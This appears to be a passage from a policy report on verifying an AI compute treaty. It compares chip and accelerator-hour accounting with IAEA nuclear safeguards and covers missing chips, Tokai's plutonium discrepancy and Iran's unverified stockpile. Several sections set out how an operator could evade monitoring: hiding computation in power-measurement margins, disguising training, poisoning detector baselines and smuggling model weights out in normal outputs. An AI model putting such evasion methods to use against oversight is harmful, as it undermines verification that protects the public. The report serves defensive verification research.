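BIS may find Nvidia's data useful because it can question the company and compare the data with export records. China would have less reason to trust it, because Nvidia makes the chips, issues their cryptographic identities and runs the service that checks them. If Nvidia wanted to help the US government hide a cluster, it could leave the cluster's chips off the list it gave to foreign inspectors, who could then verify the identity of every listed chip without discovering the missing ones.

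Letting someone else run the check removes only part of this dependence. Intel's verification service can check Nvidia chips itself instead of sending the evidence to Nvidia's service, but it still gets the expected values from Nvidia. Publishing the monitoring program's source code helps outsiders understand what the program collects, but they would also have to confirm that a given server runs the published version.

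Nvidia's commercial interests are another reason for caution. Tom's Hardware quotes Huang as saying that Nvidia had "counted every one" of its chips at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under US investigation for suspected diversion. The Shanghai data center where Bloomberg traced the rack has ties to Megaspeed, but Bloomberg found no evidence that the company had diverted hardware there, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's count may be correct, but Nvidia is not an independent inspector, because it could lose a large customer if it found a shortage.

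The same doubts would apply to Chinese chips. If Huawei built a similar system for its Ascend chips, the United States would probably not accept Huawei's word that the list was complete.

Fleet Intelligence most resembles a nuclear operator's accounting records, which the IAEA does not accept without its own checks. Under a compute treaty, inspectors from both sides could record each chip's public key and physical fingerprint at the packaging plant and keep their own copies of the list. They could then choose 307 chips at random, send the questions themselves, and open some of the servers to confirm that the chips inside are the ones answering.

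## Measuring accelerator-hours

After confirming the identity and location of every chip in a data center, inspectors need the account of accelerator-hours to find out how the operator used them. This account compares the hours available with declared jobs and idle time. Item accountancy suits the chips, but their use is continuous, so inspectors have to measure it, as they do the loose uranium at the fuel plant. Because measurements have some error, even an honest operator's account will rarely balance exactly.

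Inspectors can fairly easily establish how many hours a chip was running. Baker and colleagues suggest putting an electricity meter on each server's power supply and protecting it with cameras and tamper-evident packaging. They note that the industry already bills customers by the chip-hour. Most of the error comes from estimating how many of those hours the declared jobs needed.

Inspectors who doubt a figure for uranium powder can reweigh the drum, and powder left out of the books still exists somewhere. An hour of computing can't be stored. If there is no record of what a chip was doing at a given time, inspecting the chip later won't reveal it. Inspectors therefore have to monitor chips while they run, and a broken meter leaves a permanent gap in the record. A cheater can't stockpile unreported hours either, but can save the results, such as a half-trained model.

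### Why a busy chip may do little work

A chip can run all day and perform very few operations. According to Baker and colleagues, utilization ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the type of job, the hardware and the software.

The low utilization figures come mostly from chips waiting for memory. When a language model generates text for a single user, the chip has to read all of the model's weights to produce each token, which is a word or part of a word. An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes per second, or 1.7 trillion 16-bit weights, and it performs two operations with each weight. This comes to about 3.35 trillion operations per second, or 0.3 percent of the chip's top speed. If the chip serves 100 users at once, it can use each weight 100 times per read, and utilization rises to about a third.

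Utilization also has two definitions. Model FLOP utilization counts only the distinct operations that a job requires, while hardware FLOP utilization also counts operations that the chip repeats. Chips often repeat operations in training because they discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later. If a training step requires three units of calculation and the chip repeats one of them, it performs four, so a model utilization of 45 percent corresponds to a hardware utilization of 60 percent. In inference, the two figures are normally the same.

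### Three ways to balance the account

Baker and colleagues describe three methods for comparing the compute an operator used with the jobs it declared. All three require inspectors to confirm separately that the declared jobs ran.

The simplest method is to assume that the operator ran every job efficiently. Inspectors count the hours when the chips were active and calculate how many of them the declared jobs should have taken:

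Hours accounted for = declared model operations ÷ (top speed per hour × assumed model utilization)

A cluster of 100,000 H100s has 72 million accelerator-hours available in 30 days. If its operator spends the whole month on one declared training run at 40 percent utilization, the run uses about 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If inspectors assume 50 percent utilization, which Baker and colleagues describe as already common in training, they will calculate that the run needed only 57.6 million hours. The other 14.4 million will look suspicious, although the operator hid nothing. But if inspectors assume 40 percent and the operator secretly achieves 50, the account will balance even though the operator can finish the same run with 14.4 million hours left over.

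To be safe, inspectors have to assume a high utilization, so they overestimate how much computing honest operators with lower utilization have done. Baker and colleagues propose reducing this error by estimating the best utilization a given job can achieve in practice. Inspectors could also help operators reach that level, although this would mean sharing technology, possibly with a rival country.

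Another method starts from electricity. Inspectors measure the power that the chips draw and estimate how many operations it paid for:

Operations performed = energy used × operations per unit of energy

They then calculate how many of those operations the declared jobs explain:

Operations accounted for = declared model operations × (hardware utilization ÷ model utilization)

The cautious choice is to set the ratio in the second formula to 1, as if the chips never repeated an operation. An honest operator whose chips performed four operations for every three required could not then account for a quarter of the total. A treaty could limit repetition, but banning it entirely would make training much less efficient. The method suits inference better, since the ratio there is already 1.

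Inspectors could instead look for the physical signature of each declared job, such as the way its power draw or network traffic changes over time:

Hours accounted for = active hours that show the signature of a declared job

Inspectors could learn a job's power signature by running the job on similar chips that they trust. An honest operator would lose credit for hours in which a declared job behaved unusually, perhaps after a software update. A cheater might be able to finish a declared job in fewer hours without changing its signature. Signatures can also support the efficiency method, because a new technique that raises utilization may change the power pattern.

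### How much a 5 percent error could hide

If inspectors can account for the 72 million hours at the 100,000-chip cluster to within 5 percent, 3.6 million hours remain uncertain, enough for about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40 percent utilization. This is five times the draft treaty's limit for new models and half the EU's threshold. An operator who used the whole margin every month would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in two months.

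| Uncertainty | Accelerator-hours per month | FLOP at 40 percent utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 14.4 million | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 5 percent | 3.6 million | 5.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 percent | 720,000 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 0.3 percent | 216,000 | 3.1 × 10²³ |

The last row uses the measurement uncertainty that the IAEA expects at uranium fuel plants. Even an error of that size could hide three times the compute that the draft treaty allows for further training of older models. At a 10,000-chip cluster, each figure would be a tenth as large, though inspectors would still have to add up the errors across sites.

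### Inferring operations from power

The 5 percent in this example is an assumption, and a power meter alone would be much less accurate. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that the energy per operation on Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, varied by a factor of 13.5 with the number format. It also varied by a factor of almost two with the values of the numbers, since multiplying by zero, for example, switches fewer transistors. An operator can therefore run declared work with little energy, let inspectors believe that it took more, and use the difference for hidden work.

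Two limits apply to the hidden work. It has to fit within the energy that inspectors can't rule out as honest use, and it has to fit on the chip in the time that declared work leaves free:

Energy limit = declared share × (highest − lowest energy per declared operation) ÷ energy per hidden operation + idle-power allowance

Capacity limit = (1 − declared share) × speed in the hidden format ÷ speed in the declared format

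Both limits, like the declared share, are fractions of what the chip could do at top speed in its declared format. The smaller limit applies. In the tests, a declared 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and a hidden 8-bit operation took as little as 0.51. Uncertainty about the chip's idle power added 0.26. For an operator whose declared work takes up 42 percent of the chip's capacity:

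Energy limit = 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

Capacity limit = 0.58 × 2 = 1.16

The result can exceed 1 because an A100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Real schedules may never reach this worst case, which combines the least energy-intensive declared and hidden work with the lowest idle power. But Kimpson and colleagues built a schedule that hid 0.41 of the chip's capacity while using the same total energy as a run that did only the declared work. A meter that can't rule out this much hidden work is of little use for accounting, even when inspectors have confirmed the declared number format.

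Inspectors could narrow the range by re-running declared work on their own chips to measure how much energy it uses. This lowers the worst case to 0.34, but only if they also know the clock speed at which the operator's chips ran, which they can't yet determine with any deployable method. Without the clock speed, the worst case stays near 1. If the hidden work also has to resemble real language-model calculations, and the chip can't have been idling cold, the worst case falls to 0.059.

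Even if the figure of 0.059 held for the 100,000-chip cluster, the operator could hide about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations a month, three times as many as with the 5 percent error. Nobody knows whether it would hold, because the tests covered single A100s and relied on the chip's own energy counter.

A meter inside the chip could count operations directly. Ansari notes that H100s already have counters for this, but engineers designed them for debugging, and the operator can access them through the chip's firmware. The counters could help a regulator check a cooperative company, but a rival government would have little reason to trust them.

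### Recognizing training

A treaty that bans certain training runs but allows inference may not need an exact count of operations if inspectors can tell the two apart. In each training step, the chip runs the model on some data, works backward to find how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. Inference needs only the first of these steps. During the update, the chip mostly moves data and does little arithmetic, so its power draw dips briefly.

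Software can already recognize training when nobody tries to hide it. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from data such as power use and network traffic in cooperative data centers. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that used readings from the chips, including readings from 59 training jobs disguised as something else. It reached about 98 percent accuracy overall but caught only 43 percent of the jobs that used the hardest disguise to detect. An operator who controls the software could also replay old readings.

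A sensor outside the chip is harder to fool. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped one around the power cables of a single H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, including an idle chip. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that weren't in its training data.

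They then disguised training in four ways, for example by slowing it down or mixing it with inference, and tested each disguise on a classifier that had learned only the other three. The classifier caught at least 99 percent of training under three of the disguises. The fourth trained only a small set of added weights, in short bursts between stretches of inference. The classifier caught 48 to 88 percent of these recordings, depending on the model, and at least 98 percent with an extra check for the power dip. The disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent, so a cheater would also need more hours.

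Putting a sensor on every chip would be difficult, so inspectors may prefer a power meter for the whole building. Such a meter could detect large training runs because their power use drops about once a second, when thousands of chips switch from calculating to exchanging results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a method for detecting this pattern in a simulated data center. With at least two meter readings a second, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate.

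Only one of the eight disguises tested defeated the method over short periods, by varying the amount of work in each training step to an extreme degree. It hid up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but the method still caught at least 87 percent of the runs over a full day. In small experiments, training this way took 93 to 267 percent more compute to get the same result. Someone who wanted the benefit of 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore have to hide 1.9 to 3.7 times as much compute, which makes errors in the hours account less dangerous. These results still need to be confirmed in a real data center, where other equipment with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms.

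Network traffic inside a server may be less revealing. Scher and Thiergart consider classifying jobs this way moderately feasible, but point out that chips work closely together in both training and inference. They are less confident in counting the chips a job uses, because a state that controls the whole cluster can split a large job into small, innocent-looking ones.

Traffic in and out of a cluster could help inspectors confirm declarations. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that makes a cryptographic fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves. Inspectors could later ask the operator to produce data that match the fingerprint. The design should work for clusters of more than 100,000 chips, but an operator could smuggle out tens of megabits per second inside ordinary AI outputs. At 30 megabits per second, a terabyte of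 weights would take about three days to extract.

### Matching use to the declaration

Detectors of AI training can't account for all accelerator-hours by themselves, because an undeclared job may not be training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a version of the signature method that raises an alarm whenever a chip does something undeclared. The software learned the electrical patterns of one H200 in three states (idle, reading prompts and generating text), without any examples of training.

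The software flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including disguised training. When Kimpson hid 188 bursts of training within ordinary text generation, the software detected all of them, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared activity, but the chip was active for only about half an hour of that time. One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but at the same rate per chip, a 100,000-chip cluster would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour for inspectors.

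An alarm doesn't prove a violation, because undeclared scientific calculations also set it off. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which inspectors have to investigate. The more varied an operator's work is, the more patterns inspectors have to record in advance. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the recordings, the software flagged all prompt reading as undeclared. The test used one small model on one chip, so it doesn't show how well the method would work for a cloud company that runs thousands of different jobs.

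An operator could also corrupt the recordings by secretly training while inspectors make them. In one test, Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 windows used to set the alarm threshold. The software then missed all of the hidden run that most resembled declared work, and it raised no extra alarms that might have warned inspectors. Inspectors would have to supervise the recordings and later run some training themselves to see whether the alarm works. Their test run has to look as much like declared work as a cheater's would, because the corrupted system still caught more than 99 percent of ordinary training.

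### Re-running samples of declared work

To confirm that the declared jobs ran, inspectors can repeat small parts of each one. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints. Inspectors can start from one checkpoint, use the declared data and code, and check whether they arrive at the next. For inference, they can rerun a random sample of the prompts. To protect trade secrets, inspectors could do this work on a small cluster that both sides have secured.

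Re-running a random sample of segments saves compute. If a training run has 10,000 segments and 5 percent of them are false, a sample of 45 has a 90 percent chance of including at least one false segment, and re-running it takes less than half a percent of the original compute. But an operator could join the records of two different runs. Only the segment at the join would then be false, and a sample of 45 would almost certainly miss it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend also running tests on every segment that take little compute, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights.

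A result that inspectors can reproduce may still be fake, because an operator could work backward from a finished model to invent a plausible training history. Faking a history this way is much harder if the starting weights and the order of the data are verifiably random. That safeguard doesn't work well for some reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own data during training.

The hours account also gives operators a reason to exaggerate their declared work. An operator could claim to have run the same job more often than it did, or submit code full of calculations that it never performed. It could also declare a large model but answer users with a compressed version, which takes fewer hours, and use the hours saved for hidden work. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a check for this compression. The inspector and the operator use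 the same random seed, which fixes the randomness in the model's choice of words, and the inspector compares the outputs. Within 300 tokens, the check could distinguish a model compressed to 4-bit numbers from the original almost perfectly, with a score above 0.999 out of 1.

Small rounding differences between chips can make an honest re-run give a different answer, so a cheater could blame a mismatch on rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that inspectors could rule out this excuse for inference. Under controlled conditions, its method predicted a language model's exact outputs across four types of Nvidia chips, including the A100 and H100. *DiFR* (2025) instead allows small differences and compares outputs generated with the same randomness. Its experiments did not include speculative decoding, a common technique that saves time by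 drafting a model's output in advance and then checking it.

Some checks don't require inspectors to repeat the calculation. *TensorCommitments* (2026) describes a method in which the operator supplies a short mathematical proof with each answer, adding about 1 percent to the running time. Its detection rate was 96 percent, compared with 83 percent for an earlier fingerprinting technique, but it doesn't prove that the whole calculation was correct.

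### The draft treaty's rule on chip use

Article VII of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require countries to accept continuous, on-site verification of all chip use at declared facilities. The treaty's technical body would choose the methods, which could include inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, and re-running declared jobs at its own facility. The body could check some clusters more closely than others, depending on how likely they are to run AI and how sensitive they are for national security. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need constant physical access at first.

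The technical body could also restrict how chips operate, to make forbidden training easier to distinguish from permitted inference. It could limit the speed of connections between chips, the operations each chip performs per second, or the number formats it uses. Limiting formats would make power measurements more informative. In the A100 tests, the worst case fell from 1.16 to 0.66 when the hidden work had to use 16-bit numbers.

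If inspectors still can't rule out forbidden use, the operator has to switch the chips off, and inspectors or another approved method must continually confirm that they stay off. Confirming this is easier than measuring how much computation the chips do. Ten thousand H100s can draw 7 megawatts when busy but should draw almost nothing when disconnected, so inspectors could notice that someone was using them without knowing the utilization or the number format.

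The article doesn't specify how much uncertainty is too much. At a 100,000-chip cluster, a 1 percent error in the monthly account could hide a training run at the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. If inspectors relied on that account alone, they might have to shut down many large clusters whose operators had done nothing wrong. Reliable training detectors and slow connections between groups of chips could let more of these clusters keep running, because inspectors could then rule out a large training run without accounting for every accelerator-hour.

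## Lost, failed and unreconciled chips

Accounts of chips and accelerator-hours will sometimes fail to balance even when nobody has cheated. The IAEA has long faced this problem at bulk plants, which process uranium or plutonium as powder, liquid or gas. As at the fuel plant in the earlier example, their books almost never balance exactly, because of measurement errors and material stuck in equipment. Some material also leaves in waste that is hard to measure. For example, CNIC's *Japan's Plutonium Inventory for 2005* reports that the books of the reprocessing plant at Tokai, Japan, showed 0.6 kg more plutonium than there should have been.

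### How large a gap is too large

Random errors differ from one measurement to the next and partly cancel out. If a scale is typically off by 0.1 kg in either direction, the total for 100 drums will typically be off by about 1 kg. Systematic errors repeat, so they add up. If the scale always reads 0.1 kg too high, the total will be 10 kg too high, and weighing the drums again will give the same wrong answer. Staff can correct part of this error by weighing an object of known mass, but some usually remains.

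The IAEA combines the errors in all four parts of the balance into a standard deviation, written σMUF, which indicates how large a gap to expect when nothing is missing. If the errors are independent:

σMUF = √(σ² of beginning inventory + σ² of increases + σ² of decreases + σ² of ending inventory)

The agency then compares the material unaccounted for (MUF) with a limit, typically two or three standard deviations on either side of zero. If no material were missing, measurement error alone would push the MUF past the narrower limit about 5 percent of the time and past the wider one about 0.3 percent of the time. At the fuel plant, the standard deviation was about 1.5 kg. The ordinary gap of 2 kg was within both limits, but the 7 kg gap after a theft of 5 kg would have been more than four standard deviations from zero, too large to attribute to measurement error.

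The IAEA gives 1 percent as an example of a suitable false-alarm rate. In the 1970s, advisers to the agency proposed a 5 percent rate and a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a real loss, according to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* (Lyman 2005).

### Why large plants defeat the test

Suppose a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. The agency expects an uncertainty of 1 percent at such plants, so the standard deviation is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. For a 5 percent false-alarm rate, inspectors have to set the alarm at 1.645 standard deviations, or 132 kg. To have a 95 percent chance of setting off that alarm, a loss has to exceed it by another 1.645 standard deviations:

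Loss detected with 95 percent probability = (1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg

That is about 33 significant quantities. The table shows how likely smaller losses are to raise an alarm.

| Plutonium missing | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 percent |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6 percent |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26 percent |
| 132 kg | 16.5 | 50 percent |
| 200 kg | 25 | 80 percent |
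| 263 kg | 33 | 95 percent |

The yearly balance is therefore almost useless for detecting the loss of a single bomb's worth of plutonium. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this point in 1990 about Rokkasho, a large reprocessing plant that Japan was planning. He calculated that a loss there would have to reach 246 kg to be detected. The IAEA once set itself a relaxed target based on the same formula, but by 1991 its inspection criteria no longer mentioned it. Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, suspects that dropping it helped to conceal how little the method could detect.

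Lyman argues that the public would accept more false alarms in return for better detection, as travelers do at airports, but the improvement would be small. With a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, the plant in the example could still lose about 199 kg before inspectors had a 95 percent chance of noticing. Even if the alarm sounded in half of all years when nothing was missing, that figure would fall only to 132 kg.

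Closing the balance more often helps more. The same plant handles about 154 kg in a week, and a standard deviation of 1 percent is 1.5 kg, so a weekly balance could detect a sudden loss of about 5 kg. But a full physical inventory takes about a week by itself, so operators would have to estimate the plutonium inside the equipment while the plant ran, which adds error. A thief could also take 154 grams a week, a tenth of the weekly standard deviation, and have 8 kg after a year.

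Lyman takes the unchanged 1 percent figure as a sign that measurements barely improved between 1990 and 2001. The agency still listed that figure in 2022, but it set these values in the 1970s as a standard that plants could reach in normal operation, so the best plants may do better. Even so, measurements would have to be about 30 times as accurate to detect 8 kg missing from a yearly balance of this size. Jones (2020) argues in *Can Bulk Nuclear Fuel Facilities Be Effectively Safeguarded* that safeguards can't reliably prevent such losses and that states without nuclear weapons should not have these plants.

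Seals, cameras and on-site inspectors make theft harder than it would appear from the statistics alone, but they work best when the state cooperates. The team that designed the safeguards for Rokkasho called full cooperation between the agency, the state and the operator the most important factor in its success. A state that was stealing plutonium would be unlikely to cooperate fully.

### Tokai's missing 206 kg

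A large discrepancy can last for years without anyone having stolen anything, as it did at the Tokai reprocessing plant. Nobody can weigh the plutonium in spent fuel, so the power station calculates the amount from how its reactor ran. The reprocessing plant then dissolves the fuel and measures the plutonium in a tank. From 1977 to September 2002, Tokai measured a total of 206 kg less than the power stations had calculated. This shipper/receiver difference equaled more than 25 significant quantities.

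The IAEA had found part of the explanation years before the problem became public. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that Japan agreed in 1996 to let the agency sample the plant's liquid waste tanks. In 1998, the agency told Japan that its sampling results differed from the operator's figures. The operator then improved its measurements with help from the agency and the Japanese government.

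In April 2003, Japan's science ministry accounted for 147 kg of the difference. About 106 kg had gone into the liquid waste without passing through the measuring tank, 29 kg had decayed before measurement, and 12 kg had stuck to the fuel's metal casings. The remaining 59 kg was about 0.9 percent of the plutonium processed. The ministry considered that amount reasonable given the errors in measurements and reactor calculations, and said the IAEA had confirmed this. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) quotes the ministry as saying there was no fear that anyone had removed plutonium from the plant.

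The explanation is plausible, and the IAEA concluded that nobody had diverted any material. But 59 kg is more than seven significant quantities. Lyman questioned how the ministry could give such precise figures for waste that is hard to measure. The ministry acknowledged that the correction had taken too long.

At a neighboring plant that made plutonium fuel, powder had collected inside the sealed boxes where staff handled it. By 1994, six years after the plant opened, 69 kg was unaccounted for. The operator's instruments could measure the powder in place, but only to within about 15 percent, or 10 kg, so even if all 69 kg was in the boxes, the agency could not rule out that a significant quantity was missing. The agency wanted the operator to cut the boxes open, but the operator refused until an American campaign group made the dispute public. By November 1996, after spending $100 million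 on cleaning and replacing equipment, the operator had reduced the unaccounted-for amount to less than 10 kg.

Accounting can also reveal a real loss. In 2005, accounting staff at Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant noticed an odd shipper/receiver difference, which led to the discovery of a broken pipe. About 190 kg of plutonium had leaked into a sealed part of the building. Several safety instruments had failed to give a warning, and the leak showed up in the accounts only after eight months.

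### What makes a chip go missing from the books

A chip account, like a reactor's, should balance to zero because inspectors count whole objects, so the statistical test above is unsuitable. The IAEA's estimates of measurement error also leave out clerical mistakes, which are likely to be among the most common errors in a chip register. Inspectors have to find out what happened to each missing chip rather than decide whether the gap is small enough to ignore.

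| Cause | What inspectors find | Evidence that could settle it | How a thief could imitate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | A listed chip is no longer in its server | The dead chip, or proof of its destruction | Report a working chip as dead |
| Warranty swap | An unlisted chip in place of a listed one | The manufacturer's record of the return | Send a working chip to an accomplice for "repair" |
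| Theft | An empty slot or a dummy | The chip turning up elsewhere | Blame an outsider for the operator's own theft |
| Loss in transit | A shipment without a receipt | The carrier's records | Arrange for the shipment to disappear |
| Clerical error | A wrong serial number or location | The chip itself, somewhere else on site | Change an entry and call it a typing mistake |

Chip failures could be numerous. The best-known public record is *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which describes how Meta trained its largest model on 16,384 H100s. Training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Faults in the chips, including their memory, caused about 59 percent of these stops, or about 246. At that rate, chip faults would cause about 1,660 stops a year, or about one for every ten chips.

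That figure is for interruptions, not for chips that technicians removed. Technicians can clear some faults by restarting the server, and one bad chip may stop a job several times before anyone replaces it. Other chips may fail in testing or while idle, without interrupting a job. The H100 was also fairly new at the time, so the figure may not apply to older H100s or to later models. To estimate how many chips leave a data center, inspectors would need repair records, which operators rarely publish.

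If operators removed between 1 and 10 percent of their chips each year, a cluster of 100,000 would lose between 1,000 and 10,000 annually. Even 1,000 is more than the roughly 750 H100s at which the American rule on remote access applies. An operator could therefore hide a significant theft among ordinary failures, unless inspectors saw the failed chips or had good evidence of what happened to them.

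A warranty swap changes which serial numbers belong in the register, even if the replacement arrives on the day the old chip leaves and the total stays the same. If a technician forgets to record the new serial number, the register lists a chip that is gone and omits one that is present. The manufacturer may also repair the old chip and send it to another customer, and the chip would then appear in two places in the register until someone updated the first entry.

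Chips in transit can look like losses too. If a country receives a million chips a year and each spends two weeks on the way, then on an average day about 38,000 have left the shipper's account but not yet entered the receiver's. Inspectors would have to set an arrival deadline for each shipment, because treating every shipment without a matching receipt as missing would make real losses hard to find.

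### One error in a thousand

Suppose a register lists 5 million chips and 0.1 percent of the entries have errors that nobody can immediately explain. That leaves 5,000 chips in doubt, nearly seven times 750. To stay below 750, no more than one entry in about 6,700 could be wrong. No international register exists, so the 0.1 percent is illustrative, but few inventories with millions of entries are likely to be that accurate.

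Comparing only the total number of chips listed with the total found would hide most of the errors. If 2,500 of the 5,000 errors are listed chips that inspectors can't find and the other 2,500 are unlisted chips that they do find, the totals match exactly. A thief could exploit this by replacing 750 new chips with 750 old, unregistered ones. Inspectors therefore have to compare serial numbers one by one and count every mismatch.

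Inspectors won't know the rate of honest mistakes precisely enough to notice a theft of 750 chips from the total number of mismatches. If they knew that honest clerks made exactly one mistake per thousand entries, they would expect about 5,000 mismatches, with a standard deviation of only about 71, so 750 more would stand out. But if the rate could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.12 percent, they should expect between 4,000 and 6,000 mismatches, and 750 stolen chips would fit easily within that range. Counting the same entries again doesn't remove this uncertainty.

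The best reply is that inspectors can trace chips one by one, unlike powder. Nobody can look up where a particular gram of the 59 kg at Tokai went, but each of the 5,000 chips has a model, an owner, a last known location and probably a shipping record. Inspectors would need to explain 4,250 of them, or 85 percent, to reduce the number in doubt to 750.

Inspectors could get useful evidence with much less work by tracing a random sample. If 750 of the 5,000 mismatches were thefts, then by the IAEA's formula for sample sizes, tracing 16 mismatches would give a 90 percent chance of picking at least one stolen chip. If only 100 were thefts, inspectors would have to trace 114 for the same chance. If they traced 300 and found every chip, they could be about 95 percent confident that no more than 50 of the 5,000 were stolen.

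This makes the scaling problem much less serious for chips than for plutonium, provided that tracing produces a clear answer. Tracing usually resolves clerical errors, because inspectors can find the chip and correct the entry. Chips that owners threw away without keeping evidence are harder to resolve, because the trail ends at a scrap dealer and an honest owner may have no better explanation than a thief. If 1 percent of a 5-million-chip stock failed each year and one failure in ten had no proof of disposal, another 5,000 chips would be in doubt every year.

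Tracing must also continue until inspectors find the chip or get evidence from someone independent of the owner. An invoice and a matching label are not enough, as the dummy servers in the Super Micro case show. Inspectors should also look for patterns. Typing mistakes are likely to be scattered over many sites and models, whereas 750 mismatches involving one shipping company, or 94 complete servers from one owner, suggest theft even if each has a plausible excuse.

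### An account that nobody can check

All these methods depend on inspectors being able to visit the site, which they can't do in Iran. The IAEA estimated that the country had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent when Israel began attacking its nuclear sites on June 13, 2025. That stockpile contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. According to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), the agency reported in September 2026 that it could not establish the stockpile's current size, composition or location.

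Little had changed by the agency's next report, on November 13. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) says that Iran had not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites or enter an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared in 2025. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* adds that the whereabouts of about 8,600 kg of less enriched uranium were also unknown. The agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material.

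The agency cannot count the 440.9 kg as material unaccounted for (MUF), because calculating MUF requires subtracting an ending inventory, and it has none. Tabnak, an Iranian news site that published a Persian text of the November report, points out that the report doesn't prove that Iran diverted uranium to weapons. In June 2026, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, described a "widespread impression" that the stockpile was still where it had been before the attacks, near Isfahan. That may be right, but no inspector has measured the stockpile since the attacks.

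Under the IAEA's model agreement, its board may report a state to the UN Security Council without proof of diversion if inspectors cannot verify that no nuclear material was diverted. The board referred Iran to the council in September 2026 for the first time in 20 years, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, or make refusal a procedural violation in itself. Iran's case supports the second approach. Iran argues that it doesn't have to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it. A government that fears bombing has a reason to hide its stockpile whether or not it is making a weapon, so Iran's refusal is weaker evidence of diversion than it would be in peacetime. But the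 agency learns just as little about the uranium whatever Iran's reason for refusing, so a rule against refusal shouldn't depend on the motive.

A similar interruption would do more lasting damage to compute accounts. If inspectors regain access to Iran's uranium, they can weigh it, measure its enrichment and compare the result with the 440.9 kg. If a government shut them out of a cluster of 10,000 H100s for the same 17 months, they could later find every chip but couldn't tell from the count how much computation had been done. In those months, at the speeds assumed earlier, the chips could have performed about 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly twice the threshold in the California and New York laws.

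### How inspectors should treat each case

An inspector who finds a gap in a chip account should first give the owner a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, to show each missing chip or provide independent evidence of what happened to it. Without a deadline, discrepancies can go unresolved for years, as they did at Tokai while the parties discussed measurement methods. In the meantime, the inspector can trace a random sample of the mismatches and look for patterns among the rest. A few unexplained chips scattered over many sites do not justify an accusation, but each must still be recorded.

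Chips that remain unexplained after the deadline should stay on a national list of missing chips, by serial number, until someone finds them or proves that they no longer exist. Nuclear plants start each year's balance from the latest physical count. This is sensible for powder, but the same rule would let a chip owner write off 100 chips every year. The inspectorate should report the national total of missing chips to the other parties well before it reaches a significant quantity, and sooner if the missing chips share an owner or a route.

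If inspectors can't get in at all, they should record every chip at the site as unverified since the last check. They should not call the chips missing or carry the old count forward as if it were current. How long the stock has gone unchecked matters more here than its size. If the treaty requires a count every month, the inspectorate should notify the other parties as soon as a count is missed, whatever reason the government gives. Those parties should then plan as if the chips were in forbidden use.

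When access returns, inspectors should compare every serial number with the last verified list and test a new random sample of the chips. That would restore the account of the stock. If there are no independent monitoring records for the period without access, the accelerator-hours from that period should remain recorded as unverified, and the inspectorate should ask to examine any models the operator trained during it.

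## Retiring chips and verifying their destruction

Owners need a way to prove that worn-out chips have been destroyed, or the register will slowly fill with entries for scrapped chips. The IAEA has rules for when nuclear material may be removed from the accounts, and an owner's decision to discard it is not enough.

### How nuclear material leaves the books

Under paragraph 11 of the IAEA's model agreement, safeguards end when the agency determines that the material has been consumed, has been diluted too much to be used in any nuclear activity relevant to safeguards, or has become "practicably irrecoverable". States can request this determination. Under the NRC's *§ 75.28 Termination from IAEA safeguards* (2018), the US government makes the request and the NRC tells the companies concerned the result.

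Consumption is the clearest case, because a uranium atom that splits in a reactor stops being uranium. The operator records this as a nuclear loss. Waste is harder to judge. The fuel plant in the earlier example could permanently write off some waste as a measured discard, but the waste it stored, called retained waste, stayed under safeguards. The IAEA has a separate entry for returning retained waste to the inventory if the plant retrieves it. According to the IAEA (2010), safeguards must continue even during the disposal of spent fuel, for as long as someone might want to divert the material.

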